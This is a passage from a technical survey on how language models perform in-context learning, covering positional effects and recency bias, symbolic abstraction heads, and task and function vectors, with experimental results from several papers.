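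An early version of their test had the opposite problem because the replacement outputs came from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so they still contained information about the right class. The 79 heads then appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 nats on symbols, but with properly matched prompts they fell 0.28 nats short.

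## What position and order contribute

A head that scores labels only by class gives the same result regardless of the order of the demonstrations. Real models also encode position, and their answers depend on order to some extent.

"Position" can mean three things. In the film prompt, the *place* of the label foo is the number of tokens up to it. Its *demonstration number* is 1, because it belongs to the first demonstration. Its *role* is that of a label, as opposed to a text or an arrow. If every demonstration has $L$ tokens, these are tied together:

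$$t = L(i-1) + r$$

Here $t$ is a token's position in the prompt, $i$ is the number of its demonstration, and $r$ is its position within that demonstration, which determines its role. When all demonstrations have the same length, a state that encodes $t$ also determines $i$ and $r$, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of another.

Swapping the two demonstrations in the film prompt doesn't change the right answer. So the answer shouldn't depend on where foo appears in the prompt, or on whether it is in the first or second demonstration, as long as foo stays paired with the favourable review.

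Models encode place in different ways. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each place to the token's embedding. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models instead rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on place, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens:

$$\text{score}(t,j)=\frac{q_t^{\top}R_{j-t}\,k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

where $R_{j-t}$ is a rotation set by that distance. These models don't rotate the values, so place affects a token's state only through attention.

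### States at nearby places

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues tested whether the state at a separator depends on where its text appears. They put film reviews after different numbers of demonstrations and compared the layer-24 states at the colon. States from the same review were more alike than states from different reviews, but in both cases they were especially alike when their positions were close.

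Cho and colleagues suggest that positional similarity contributes to recency bias, the tendency of later demonstrations to influence the answer more. If the state at the final colon resembles the states at recent colons because of their positions, it may also match the label states that contain information copied from those colons.

However, each extra demonstration changes the position, the demonstration number and the amount of context at once. The same study found that separators represent their texts better after more demonstrations. States after three and four demonstrations could therefore be similar because the model's confidence about the task was similar. Shifting a review with neutral filler text instead of extra demonstrations would isolate the effect of position.

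### Recency bias

Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to positional embeddings, which affect attention scores in both shallow and deep layers. In their account, the final position first gathers a mixture of the query's text, nearby demonstrations and distant ones. A few heads in the deep layers then compare this mixture with each label. Positional embeddings could favour recent demonstrations at either step.

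Removing the effect of positional embeddings from these heads reduced recency bias by 17%. This is some evidence that positional embeddings contribute to the bias through these heads, but most of the bias remained. The change did not alter the shallow layers, so the final position could still have gathered more information from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones. Other heads could also have contributed to the remaining bias.

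In the main experiments, each prompt had two demonstrations with one label followed by two with the other, and the query always belonged to the same class as the last two. A model that repeated the latest label would have scored 100%. Disabling these heads greatly reduced accuracy, but part of that drop may reflect the loss of a preference for recent labels rather than a failure to match classes.

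A small preference for recent labels matters most when the class match is weak. Suppose a head gives matching labels a score of 3 and others 0, but adds 0.7 to the latest label. If the latest label doesn't match, it contributes $e^{0.7}=2.0$ to the softmax, compared with 20.1 for each matching label. If matching labels score only 0.5, each contributes 1.6, so the latest label gets more attention than any one of them.

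### Heads that work against the latest label

Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads, which they call brakes, whose output opposes the label the model saw most recently. Removing these heads nearly triples the margin and leaves the model biased towards the latest label.

Correcting for recency can't explain such a large increase by itself. Suppose the brakes lower the latest label by $b$ nats and do nothing else. Removing them raises the margin by $b$ if the latest label is right and lowers it by $b$ if it is wrong. If each case makes up half of the prompts, the average change is zero:

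$$\tfrac12(+b)+\tfrac12(-b)=0$$

For the average margin to rise so much, the brake heads must normally suppress the right label more than the wrong one. They might, for instance, suppress whichever label the model already favours. They also reduce the influence of a label's ordinary meaning, which is unrelated to recency. So the model has heads that reduce recency bias, but they probably do other things too.

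### A circuit for abstract patterns

In other tasks, the position of an item is part of what the model has to learn. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied prompts like this one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

These examples follow the ABA rule, so the correct continuation is "ks". Under the ABB rule, it would be "ixe". The items are random tokens, so the model can't rely on their meanings. Llama 3.1 70B reached 95% accuracy with two examples.

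Yang and colleagues propose a circuit with three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the third item attend to the earlier item that matches it. They write an abstract variable, A or B, that indicates which item that was.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the final separator attend to the third items of the examples and predict which variable comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* look up that variable in the query and copy the token that goes with it, here ks.

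The third item therefore has a role like that of a label token, since it holds a summary of its example for later tokens to read. The abstraction heads can write this summary without copying the token itself. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values at the first two items, the head's output is roughly

$$o_3 \approx W_O\left(A_{3,1}\,v_1 + A_{3,2}\,v_2\right)$$

Under ABA, nearly all of this attention goes to the first item, so the output is close to $W_O v_1$. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that $v_1$ and $v_2$ contain only each item's relative position within the example. If so, the output would represent "same as the first item", regardless of what that item was.

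To find the heads, they used pairs of prompts with the same tokens and the same right answer but different rules:

| Rule | Example | Query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ks, ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege, iac, iac | ixe, ks | ks |

The third item of the example is iac in both prompts. If the state at that token holds the rule, patching it from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change the answer to ixe, the second item of the ABA query. Since ixe is wrong in both original prompts, the patch can't produce it by carrying over the ABB prompt's answer.

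Patching the outputs of certain early heads at the third items moved the prediction in this direction, as did patching middle-layer heads at the final separator. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and swapped the two query items. When they removed the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell towards zero. With low-scoring or random heads, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

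All three kinds of head appeared in the nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models tested. The four GPT-2 models performed poorly on the task and didn't show clear evidence of abstraction heads.

### Is the variable more than a relative position?

The values at the first two items matched the pattern expected for abstract variables, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the tokens. But variable A is by definition the item in first place, and variable B the item in second place, so this result doesn't show whether the values represent variables or positions.

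Yang and colleagues separated position from the variable in the symbolic induction heads, whose query and key vectors determine where they attend. These vectors could encode the variable just before the current item, as in an ordinary induction head, or the current item's position within its example. Both hypotheses predict the same similarities between vectors for the ABA and ABB rules. They therefore used three four-item rules, AABA, ABCB and ABCC, and compared the vectors at the third and fourth items.

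| Vectors in symbolic induction heads | Correlation with place within the example | Correlation with the previous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Query vectors | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Keys | 0.73 | 0.29 |

An item's position within the example fits better in both cases, so the heads that continue the pattern seem to find the right item mainly by that position. This doesn't show what they copy from the item, and the researchers didn't run the same test on the abstraction heads.

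The third item's position is the same under both rules, but the output of Llama 3.1 70B's abstraction heads differs, so the heads write more than that position. At a minimum, their output indicates which earlier position held the same token as the third item.

A linear probe trained to tell A from B in the heads' outputs was also accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens, scoring 98.63% for abstraction heads and 98.10% for symbolic induction heads. This shows that the variable doesn't depend on particular tokens, but it could still depend on position, because the layout of the examples never changed. Varying the amount of filler between the items would test that.

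Verbal analogies, another of their tasks, are harder to explain by position. For example, "lazy : idle" is a pair of synonyms and "energetic : idle" a pair of antonyms. The words are in the same positions in both pairs, so a state at "idle" that distinguishes the tasks must hold something about the relation between the words. Yang and colleagues found heads in early layers that produce such a state. But the scores of abstraction heads on this task had a correlation of only 0.08 with their scores on ABA and ABB. The name "abstraction heads" may therefore cover different heads, some of which write information about position and others about relations.

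### Moving the signal to another place

The experiment in which Wessel patched head outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts also bears on position. Patching each stage of the circuit separately shows where the gain in accuracy comes from. All figures are percentages:

| Model and rule | No patch | Abstraction heads | Symbolic induction heads | Symbolic induction heads, no shared tokens | Retrieval heads | All stages |
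|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, ABA | 16.5 | 19.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ABB | 57.0 | 57.5 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ABA | 59.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ABB | 66.5 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, ABA | 27.0 | 57.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, ABB | 55.0 | 72.5 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 |

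The abstraction heads write at the third item, so patching only these heads measures how much better the example's own summary is when nine examples precede it. This summary accounts for a large part of the improvement in Llama and Qwen3 but almost none in Gemma-2, where the improvement comes from heads at the end of the prompt.

Patching retrieval heads also raises accuracy a lot, but this is weaker evidence about the rule because the two prompts have the same query, so the patched output can contain the answer itself. Patching from prompts with no shared tokens avoids this problem. It worked as well as the ordinary patch in Llama, but only about 69% as well on ABA in Gemma-2 and 52% as well in Qwen3. The signal in those two models therefore seems to include information about the particular tokens.

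These patches also move information to a different position. Each example has six tokens, so the final separator and the third item of the last example both come 54 tokens earlier in a prompt with one example than in a prompt with ten. The third item's demonstration number also changes from 10 to 1. The patched outputs still work even though only the token's role stays the same, so the model can use them without their original position or demonstration number.

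Wessel also patched into prompts that contained only the query, where the final separator comes 60 tokens earlier. Gemma-2 rarely followed either rule without examples. Patching 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, out of 208 heads, raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 8% to 73% on ABB. Given the same query, Gemma-2 produced the query's first item when the patch came from an ABA prompt and its second when the patch came from an ABB prompt.

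A single fixed vector for each rule worked even better. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads at the end of ten-example prompts, added them together to make a function vector, and injected it into layer 12 at the final separator of a prompt without examples. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Intervention | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Function vector | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65.0 | 89.0 |
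| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13.0 | 28.5 |
| Random vector of the same size | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The vector is an average over many prompts, so it can't contain the answer to a new query. It can indicate that the answer is the first or second item, but the retrieval heads then have to find that item. This explains why removing the retrieval heads does much more damage than removing the symbolic induction heads, whose output the vector largely replaces.

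However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. With the vector at its natural size, accuracy on ABA was 2%, and at five times that size it was 22%. The experiment shows that the later heads can follow such a signal, but the signal was much stronger than the model normally produces.

### When models learn roles instead of tokens

A model doesn't need an abstract variable if it can tell each token's role from the token itself. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small transformers from scratch. Each prompt had one ABA or ABB example followed by a two-item query, with no separators.

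Researchers averaged the model's states at the third item separately over many ABA and many ABB prompts. In each new prompt, they subtracted the average for that prompt's rule from the third item's state and added the average for the other rule, in every layer. If the model uses a variable that encodes the rule, this change should make it follow the opposite rule. The answer almost never flipped when the model was trained on 200 different prompts, but it flipped every time with 100,000 or more.

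The small number of prompts also stopped the models from generalising, so another comparison is more informative. Li and Webb made some tokens appear only as A during training and others only as B. When every token had a fixed role, the models still answered new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but swapping the variable almost never changed their answers. When any token could have either role, the swap changed the answer 98% of the time. Two models can therefore do equally well on ordinary prompts while storing different things at the third item.

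The models developed abstraction heads but not the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in large models. Instead, they kept the query's two items in separate parts of the final state and rotated those parts according to the rule, which moved the correct item into the part that determines the output. Even a network without attention responded to the swap in every run, so learning such a variable doesn't require attention.

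Li and Webb also trained models to match entities with their attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the answer is "tall". They found that the models mark an entity and its attribute with a shared identifier. In a demonstration, such an identifier could link a text to its label. But all their prompts had the same five-token layout, so the identifier might only mean "first pair" or "second pair".

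### Tasks that need order

Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, prove that some tasks are impossible for a one-layer model without positional information. Their simplest task is to complete sequences of the form $abca$, where the last item repeats the first. Without positions, the model's prediction from the first three items has the form

$$f(\{a,b\},\,c)$$

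The model can distinguish the current item from the earlier two, but it cannot distinguish the order of those two. It therefore makes the same prediction for $abc$ and $bac$, although the right answers are $a$ and $b$ respectively. If the two sequences are equally likely, no model with this limitation can be right more than half the time.

Extra layers can remove this limit because, under the causal rule, the state at the first item depends only on that item, while the state at the second depends on both. Swapping the items therefore changes what the next layer receives. In experiments with 20 different tokens, models without positional embeddings reached 30% accuracy with one layer and 89% with five. With positional embeddings, even a one-layer model reached 100%. The theorem therefore shows that the task requires information about order, but not that a deep model needs explicit positional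 embeddings.

These sequences contain no demonstrations, but in a harder version the model must infer from an earlier example block whether to repeat the first or second item. With learned positional embeddings and the larger embedding size, one-layer models scored about 50%, while five-layer models scored 97% on one rule and 98% on the other. Position alone is not enough for this task because the model also has to compare the items in the example before it can apply the rule to the query, as in the circuit for ABA and ABB.

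Other tasks don't require order. Wibisono and Wang prove that, under certain conditions, a model that averages word vectors, with no attention or positions, can complete lists of countries and capitals. It only has to learn that pairs such as France and Paris often occur in the same sentence.

Transformers may rely on order even when they don't have to. Researchers trained transformers and averaging models on artificial sentences in which a capital could appear anywhere relative to its country, but the three-letter Olympic code always came directly after the country. With one to five examples in the prompt, the averaging model named the right capital 65% to 82% of the time, while the transformer did so at most 34% of the time. The transformer named the right code 77% to 100% of the time.

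The film prompt requires some information about order. Swapping foo and bar changes the right answer but leaves the prompt with exactly the same words, so a model that ignored order entirely couldn't distinguish the two prompts. The model only needs to pair each text with the label after it. Once the state at foo contains the class of its text, the right answer no longer depends on where foo is, so any preference for the latest label is a bias.

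In the ABA and ABB tasks, by contrast, the rule is about position, so the summary at the third item has to include relative position in order to identify which earlier item the third one repeats. But the rule is the same in every example, so nothing is gained by favouring the last example.

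## From one summary per demonstration to a single task vector

When every demonstration follows the same rule, as in the capitals prompt, there is little need for the model to keep their summaries separate. It could combine them at the end of the prompt into one representation of the task and apply that to the query. Two research groups independently proposed this in 2023. One group took the state from the end of a prompt with demonstrations, inserted it into a prompt without them, and called this state a task vector. The other introduced the function vector, which is a sum of attention head outputs. Wessel later used the same kind of sum in pattern tasks.

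### Moving the state at the final arrow

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the early layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and the later layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$:

$$T([S,x]) \approx f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta=\mathcal{A}(S)$$

In an ordinary run, the final arrow can attend to both the query and the demonstrations in every layer, so the two steps overlap. Hendel and colleagues separated them like this:

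1. Run the model on the demonstrations and a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Save the state at the final arrow after layer $L$.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →".
4. At layer $L$, replace the arrow's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model answers "Yellow", the saved state must have carried the task, because the second run contains no demonstrations. The replacement also overwrites whatever information about corn was stored at the arrow, so later layers have to retrieve it from the query again.

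"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and chose the layer $L$ using separate examples. Inserting the state kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the models reached 10% to 20% accuracy without it.

They also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. Figures are percentages:

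| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92 | 77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95 | 78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96 | 95 |

The layers after $L$ could still attend to the demonstrations, but the inserted vector mostly determined the model's output. For these tasks, the final position therefore seems to have received most of the information it uses from the demonstrations by layer $L$. In the classification prompts that Gao and Gao studied, however, information was still moving from the labels to the final position in the upper layers.

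### Building a function vector from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the end of the prompt. For each head $h$ and task $t$, they averaged the head's output at the final token over many prompts, which gives $\bar a_h^t$. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, where France might come before Tokyo, and replaced that one head's output with its average. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer $y$:

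$$\text{score}(h)=P(y\mid \tilde p,\; a_h:=\bar a_h^t)-P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. They averaged the scores over tasks and prompts, took the set $H$ of the highest-scoring heads (10 of the 448 in GPT-J), and added up their average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in H}\bar a_h^t$$

They added the function vector $v_t$ to the final token's state about a third of the way through the network. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations.

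| Model | Added at the final token | Shuffled labels | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | Nothing | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Average state at the final token | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Nothing | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Function vector | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The vector works better with shuffled labels than with no demonstrations because mismatched pairs still show the type of answer, as they did in Gemma-2. The vector then has to add only the relation between input and answer, not the type as well.

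The average state did poorly without demonstrations, although Hendel and colleagues had succeeded with a similar state. Hendel and colleagues replaced the state at the arrow, whereas Todd and colleagues added to it. Hendel and colleagues also chose the best layer for each model. How well a task vector works therefore depends a good deal on how the experimenter inserts it.

Todd and colleagues tested whether the function vector is only a list of likely answers. When they converted the vector for the capital cities task directly into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built a new vector that matched the original's 100 most likely words. Its accuracy was 58% on capital cities, compared with 83% for the original, but only 6% on capitalising words, compared with 71%. So the function vector contains information about the operation beyond a list of likely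 outputs.

Some operations can even be combined by arithmetic. To get a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list", they computed

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{last item}}+v_{\text{first capital}}-v_{\text{first item}}$$

In GPT-J, this vector reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted in the usual way and 32% for prompting with ten demonstrations. The same method reached only 6% for translating the last word into French, so the parts of a task don't always separate cleanly.

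The vector had much less effect when added in late layers. This suggests that it starts a computation that later layers have to carry out, as in Wessel's pattern tasks, where the retrieval heads still had to find the answer.

### How much of the template the vector keeps

A vector that represents only the task should not depend on the prompt's format. Todd and colleagues added their vector to prompts that had no demonstrations and used 20 other templates, and GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 6% to 40%. With the vector, accuracy in the original template was 57.5%, so the vector also works in other templates, but less well.

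Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for the same concept from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, although each made the model do its task. They also found other attention heads that affect the answer less but whose outputs represent the concept more consistently across formats. Some of the difference between the vectors may be necessary, since a multiple-choice answer is a letter and an open-ended one is a word.

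An inserted vector can also work without resembling anything the model normally computes. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them from a prompt. The trained vectors were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at arbitrary layers and positions. This shows that later layers can use a wide range of inserted vectors, so a successful insertion is weak evidence that the model itself forms a single vector at that place. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) provides some correlational evidence that the model forms something similar. It found that how well a model's representations encode the task predicts how well the model learns in context.

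### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Function-vector heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' labels, as induction heads would in such prompts. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It scored induction heads by their attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, and function-vector heads with the method of Todd and colleagues.

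In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both function-vector and induction scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are related, as a top head on one usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

This overlap affects what happens when researchers remove heads. Removing induction heads initially hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy a lot. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

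Part of this result comes from how they chose the heads. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot prompts, so it tends to pick heads that matter for those prompts. Testing on different tasks from those used for scoring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The induction score measures only literal repetition, so a head that matches a query to labels by class, like Gao and Gao's readers, could score low on it. So the experiment is good evidence against literal copying as the main mechanism, but it doesn't rule out looser matching.

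Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, except in the smaller models.

The two kinds of head are also connected in training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later fell, but no induction head showed the reverse pattern. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied.

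### From the label tokens to the vector

Function vectors describe the state at the end of the prompt but not how it forms. To trace how it forms, Bakalova and colleagues found the ten strongest function-vector heads for each of their five tasks in Gemma-2 2B. These heads mostly moved information from the label tokens to the final separator, so they collect the summaries stored at the labels.

The attention formula already implies that a function vector is a sum over demonstrations. A head's output at the final position $t$ splits exactly into one part for each demonstration and a remainder for all other tokens:

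$$o_t=\sum_i s_i+s_{\text{rest}},\qquad s_i=W_O\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{demonstration } i}A_{t,j}\,v_j$$

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang and colleagues found that the sum of such signals from the individual examples approximates the model's overall representation of the task. But each example's attention weight depends on the other examples, which is how clear examples outweigh ambiguous ones.

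In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) broke this process into smaller pieces in Gemma-1 2B using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Task vectors don't decompose cleanly this way, so the researchers adjusted the feature weights to use as few features as possible while the rebuilt vector still made the model do the task. This removed 50% to 80% of the active features without reducing the vector's effect.

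Two families of features stood out. Task-detection features are active where a task has just been completed, and 96.8% of their activation in the prompts was on the demonstrations' outputs. Task-execution features are active just before the answer, and 89.8% of their activation was on the arrows. In ordinary text, an execution feature for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the model has processed "cold".

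To test whether detection features activate execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the strongest detection feature for each task while holding attention patterns fixed. The matching execution feature became much less active on most tasks. The effect was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for putting a verb in the "-ing" form.

This fits a sequence in which representations at the labels encode which task was performed, and those at the final arrow help the model perform it again. But the analysis pools all the labels into one group and all the arrows into another, so, as Bakalova and colleagues point out, it can't show whether each demonstration contributes separately. Execution features are also active at the earlier arrows, where they may only help predict the next label.

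### One global vector or several local ones

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the summaries at the labels always combine into one usable vector. They call the state at the final separator the global task vector and the states at the labels local task vectors. They inserted the global vector into a prompt that contained only a query, and the local vectors into a prompt with unrelated demonstrations and random answers, as in the string-length patch described earlier.

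These are percentage accuracies in LLaMA-7B at the best layer. The model has to learn the categories in the last four rows from the prompt.

| Task | Intact prompt | Global, from one prompt | Global, averaged over prompts | Local, from one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 86 | 83 | 92 | 80 |
| Antonyms | 86 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| Person to religion | 87 | 49 | 71 | 80 |
| Length of strings of a and b | 79 | 49 | 63 | 66 |
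| Length of varied strings | 80 | 55 | 56 | 65 |
| Digit of 5 or more | 69 | 63 | 57 | 65 |
| Pair with $y \ge x$ | 59 | 53 | 49 | 59 |

For capitals, the global vector works as well as the full prompt. For the learned categories, its accuracy is mostly near the 50% expected from guessing between the labels, and the local vectors usually do better.

However, the comparison is biased towards the local vectors because their prompt still shows that the answers are 0 and 1, while the global vector has to supply this information. Zheng and colleagues report that when the global vector failed, the model often answered with some other token. The local vectors also don't always have the advantage. In Vicuna-7B, the averaged global vector reached 80% on the task with pairs, compared with 57% for the intact prompt. In Pythia-12B, it reached 72% on strings of a and b, compared with 59% for the local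 vectors.

On the capitals task, local vectors were most effective in layers 6 to 10 and global vectors in layers 12 to 15, as we would expect if information moves from the labels to the end of the prompt. On the learned categories, local vectors helped in the middle layers, but no effective global vector followed.

### Why combining the summaries can lose the rule

Arithmetic shows why combining the summaries works for capitals but not for the film prompt. Suppose each label state in the capitals prompt is $R+e_i$, where $R$ represents "the output is the input's capital" and $e_i$ represents the particular country and city. Averaging the states keeps $R$, the part that belongs in a task vector, and shrinks the parts specific to each demonstration.

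We can write a label state in the film prompt as $(c,l)$, where $c$ is +1 after a favourable text and −1 after an unfavourable one, and $l$ is +1 for foo and −1 for bar.

| Rule | State at foo | State at bar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable texts get foo | $(+1,+1)$ | $(-1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Favourable texts get bar | $(-1,+1)$ | $(+1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ |

The averages are identical even though the two rules are opposites. The rules differ in how they pair $c$ with $l$, and averaging $c$ and $l$ separately loses that pairing. Subtracting the state at bar from the state at foo would preserve the pairing, giving $(2,2)$ for one rule and $(-2,2)$ for the other. But attention weights are never negative, so a single head can't subtract one label's value from another's.

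The final position usually avoids this cancellation by attending more to the labels that match the query, but this creates another problem for a global vector. If the dummy query is a favourable review, the final arrow retrieves foo. The saved state then holds that answer and pushes the model towards foo on every new query, which is right half the time. This would explain why the vector often fails on learned categories even when it comes from a single prompt rather than an average over several.

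Zheng and colleagues also averaged the label states within each prompt before inserting them. The results were generally poor, which they take as evidence that local vectors hold different information and that averaging destroys it. But in LLaMA-7B, accuracy on strings of a and b was 66% with or without this averaging, while accuracy on capitals fell from 80% to zero. The arithmetic implies the opposite pattern, so the intervention probably damaged something more basic, such as the cues to the kind of answer.

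### A vector that acts like one demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inserted task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones, and uses this to explain the limits of task vectors. The 2026 version calls this conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations".

The argument starts from a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. When such a model has learned to do linear regression in context, it predicts roughly as follows:

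$$\hat y=W'x_q,\qquad W'\propto\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$$

Each demonstration adds one term to the matrix $W'$. With a task vector, there is only one combined demonstration, with input $\sum_i\beta_i x_i$ and output $\sum_i\beta_i y_i$, so

$$W'\propto\Big(\sum_i\beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\beta_i x_i\Big)^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector. It therefore cannot represent mappings that need more than one output direction.

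Switching the case of a letter is a small example. Let $a=(1,0)$ stand for a lowercase letter and $A=(0,1)$ for its capital. The demonstrations are $a\to A$ and $A\to a$, and using both gives the right matrix:

$$W'=Aa^{\top}+aA^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'a=A,\quad W'A=a$$

Combining them first with weights of ½ makes the input and the output both $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$:

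$$W'=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'a=W'A=(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$$

The prediction now supports lowercase and uppercase equally, whatever the input letter. Choosing other weights doesn't help in general. If a rank-one matrix maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both must be multiples of the same vector, so $y=cx$. Applying the matrix twice gives $x=c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the only two-way mappings that work are copying and negation.

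Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B by mixing each task with its inverse. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with ten demonstrations, then with the task vector.

| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
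| English to Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |

On the mixed letter task, the model usually gave the right letter, but its case was wrong about half the time, as the small example predicts. The exceptions were copying (98% with the vector) and antonyms (73%), which Dong and colleagues identify with $y=x$ and $y=-x$.

The limit can't apply literally to large models. Capitalising 26 different letters also needs more than one output direction if the letters have independent representations, yet the vector works 91% of the time. The model's weights probably already contain the mapping, and the vector only selects it. On that view, copying and antonyms succeed because one familiar operation covers both directions. Another possible reason mixed tasks fail is that the vector comes from a prompt whose own query needed a capital, so it represents only "make it uppercase". Counting errors separately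 by direction and by type of original query would help distinguish these explanations.

The vector can also outperform an ordinary single demonstration. On grammatical tasks, LLaMA-13B scored 85% with the vector and no demonstrations in the prompt, compared with 56% with one real demonstration. On factual tasks, the two were about equal, at 69% and 70%. The word "representative" in the name therefore matters, because the vector draws on ten demonstrations even if it works like one.

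Several task vectors might hold more information than one. Dong and colleagues replaced the state at every arrow in a prompt, instead of only the last, with a different task vector. With four demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy on mixed tasks was 67.2% with no vectors, 70.4% with one, and 72.5% with one at every arrow. The gain from using several vectors is small, and the extra vectors came from extra prompts, so the model also had more examples to draw on.

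Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, reach a similar conclusion from a much wider range of tasks. They built a dataset of 3,096 tasks with 30 examples each and found that task vectors in Llama-3-8B work best at around layer 15, but that their performance varies greatly by type of task. Complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks. The 18 tasks in the original work, each with a one-token answer, were well suited to a single vector.

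### The type of task and the particular pairs

Some prompts contain pairs that no general rule can predict. If the demonstrations say that Tim plays basketball and Anna plays tennis, a vector averaged over many such prompts could encode that the answer is a sport, but not which sport goes with Tim. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, calls the first kind of information "schema" and the second "binding", and argues that models handle them by separate mechanisms.

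To test the schema, Kim replaced the output of a late MLP at the end of a prompt with the output from another prompt. Across eight models, a replacement from the same kind of task kept 113.8% of the demonstrations' effect on the probability of suitable answers, such as sports (over 100% because the replacement sometimes strengthened the effect), while one from a different kind of task kept 0.9%. To test binding, Kim replaced the whole residual stream at the end of a prompt where Tim played tennis with one from a prompt where Tim played basketball. The model switched to the other prompt's answer 62% of the time.

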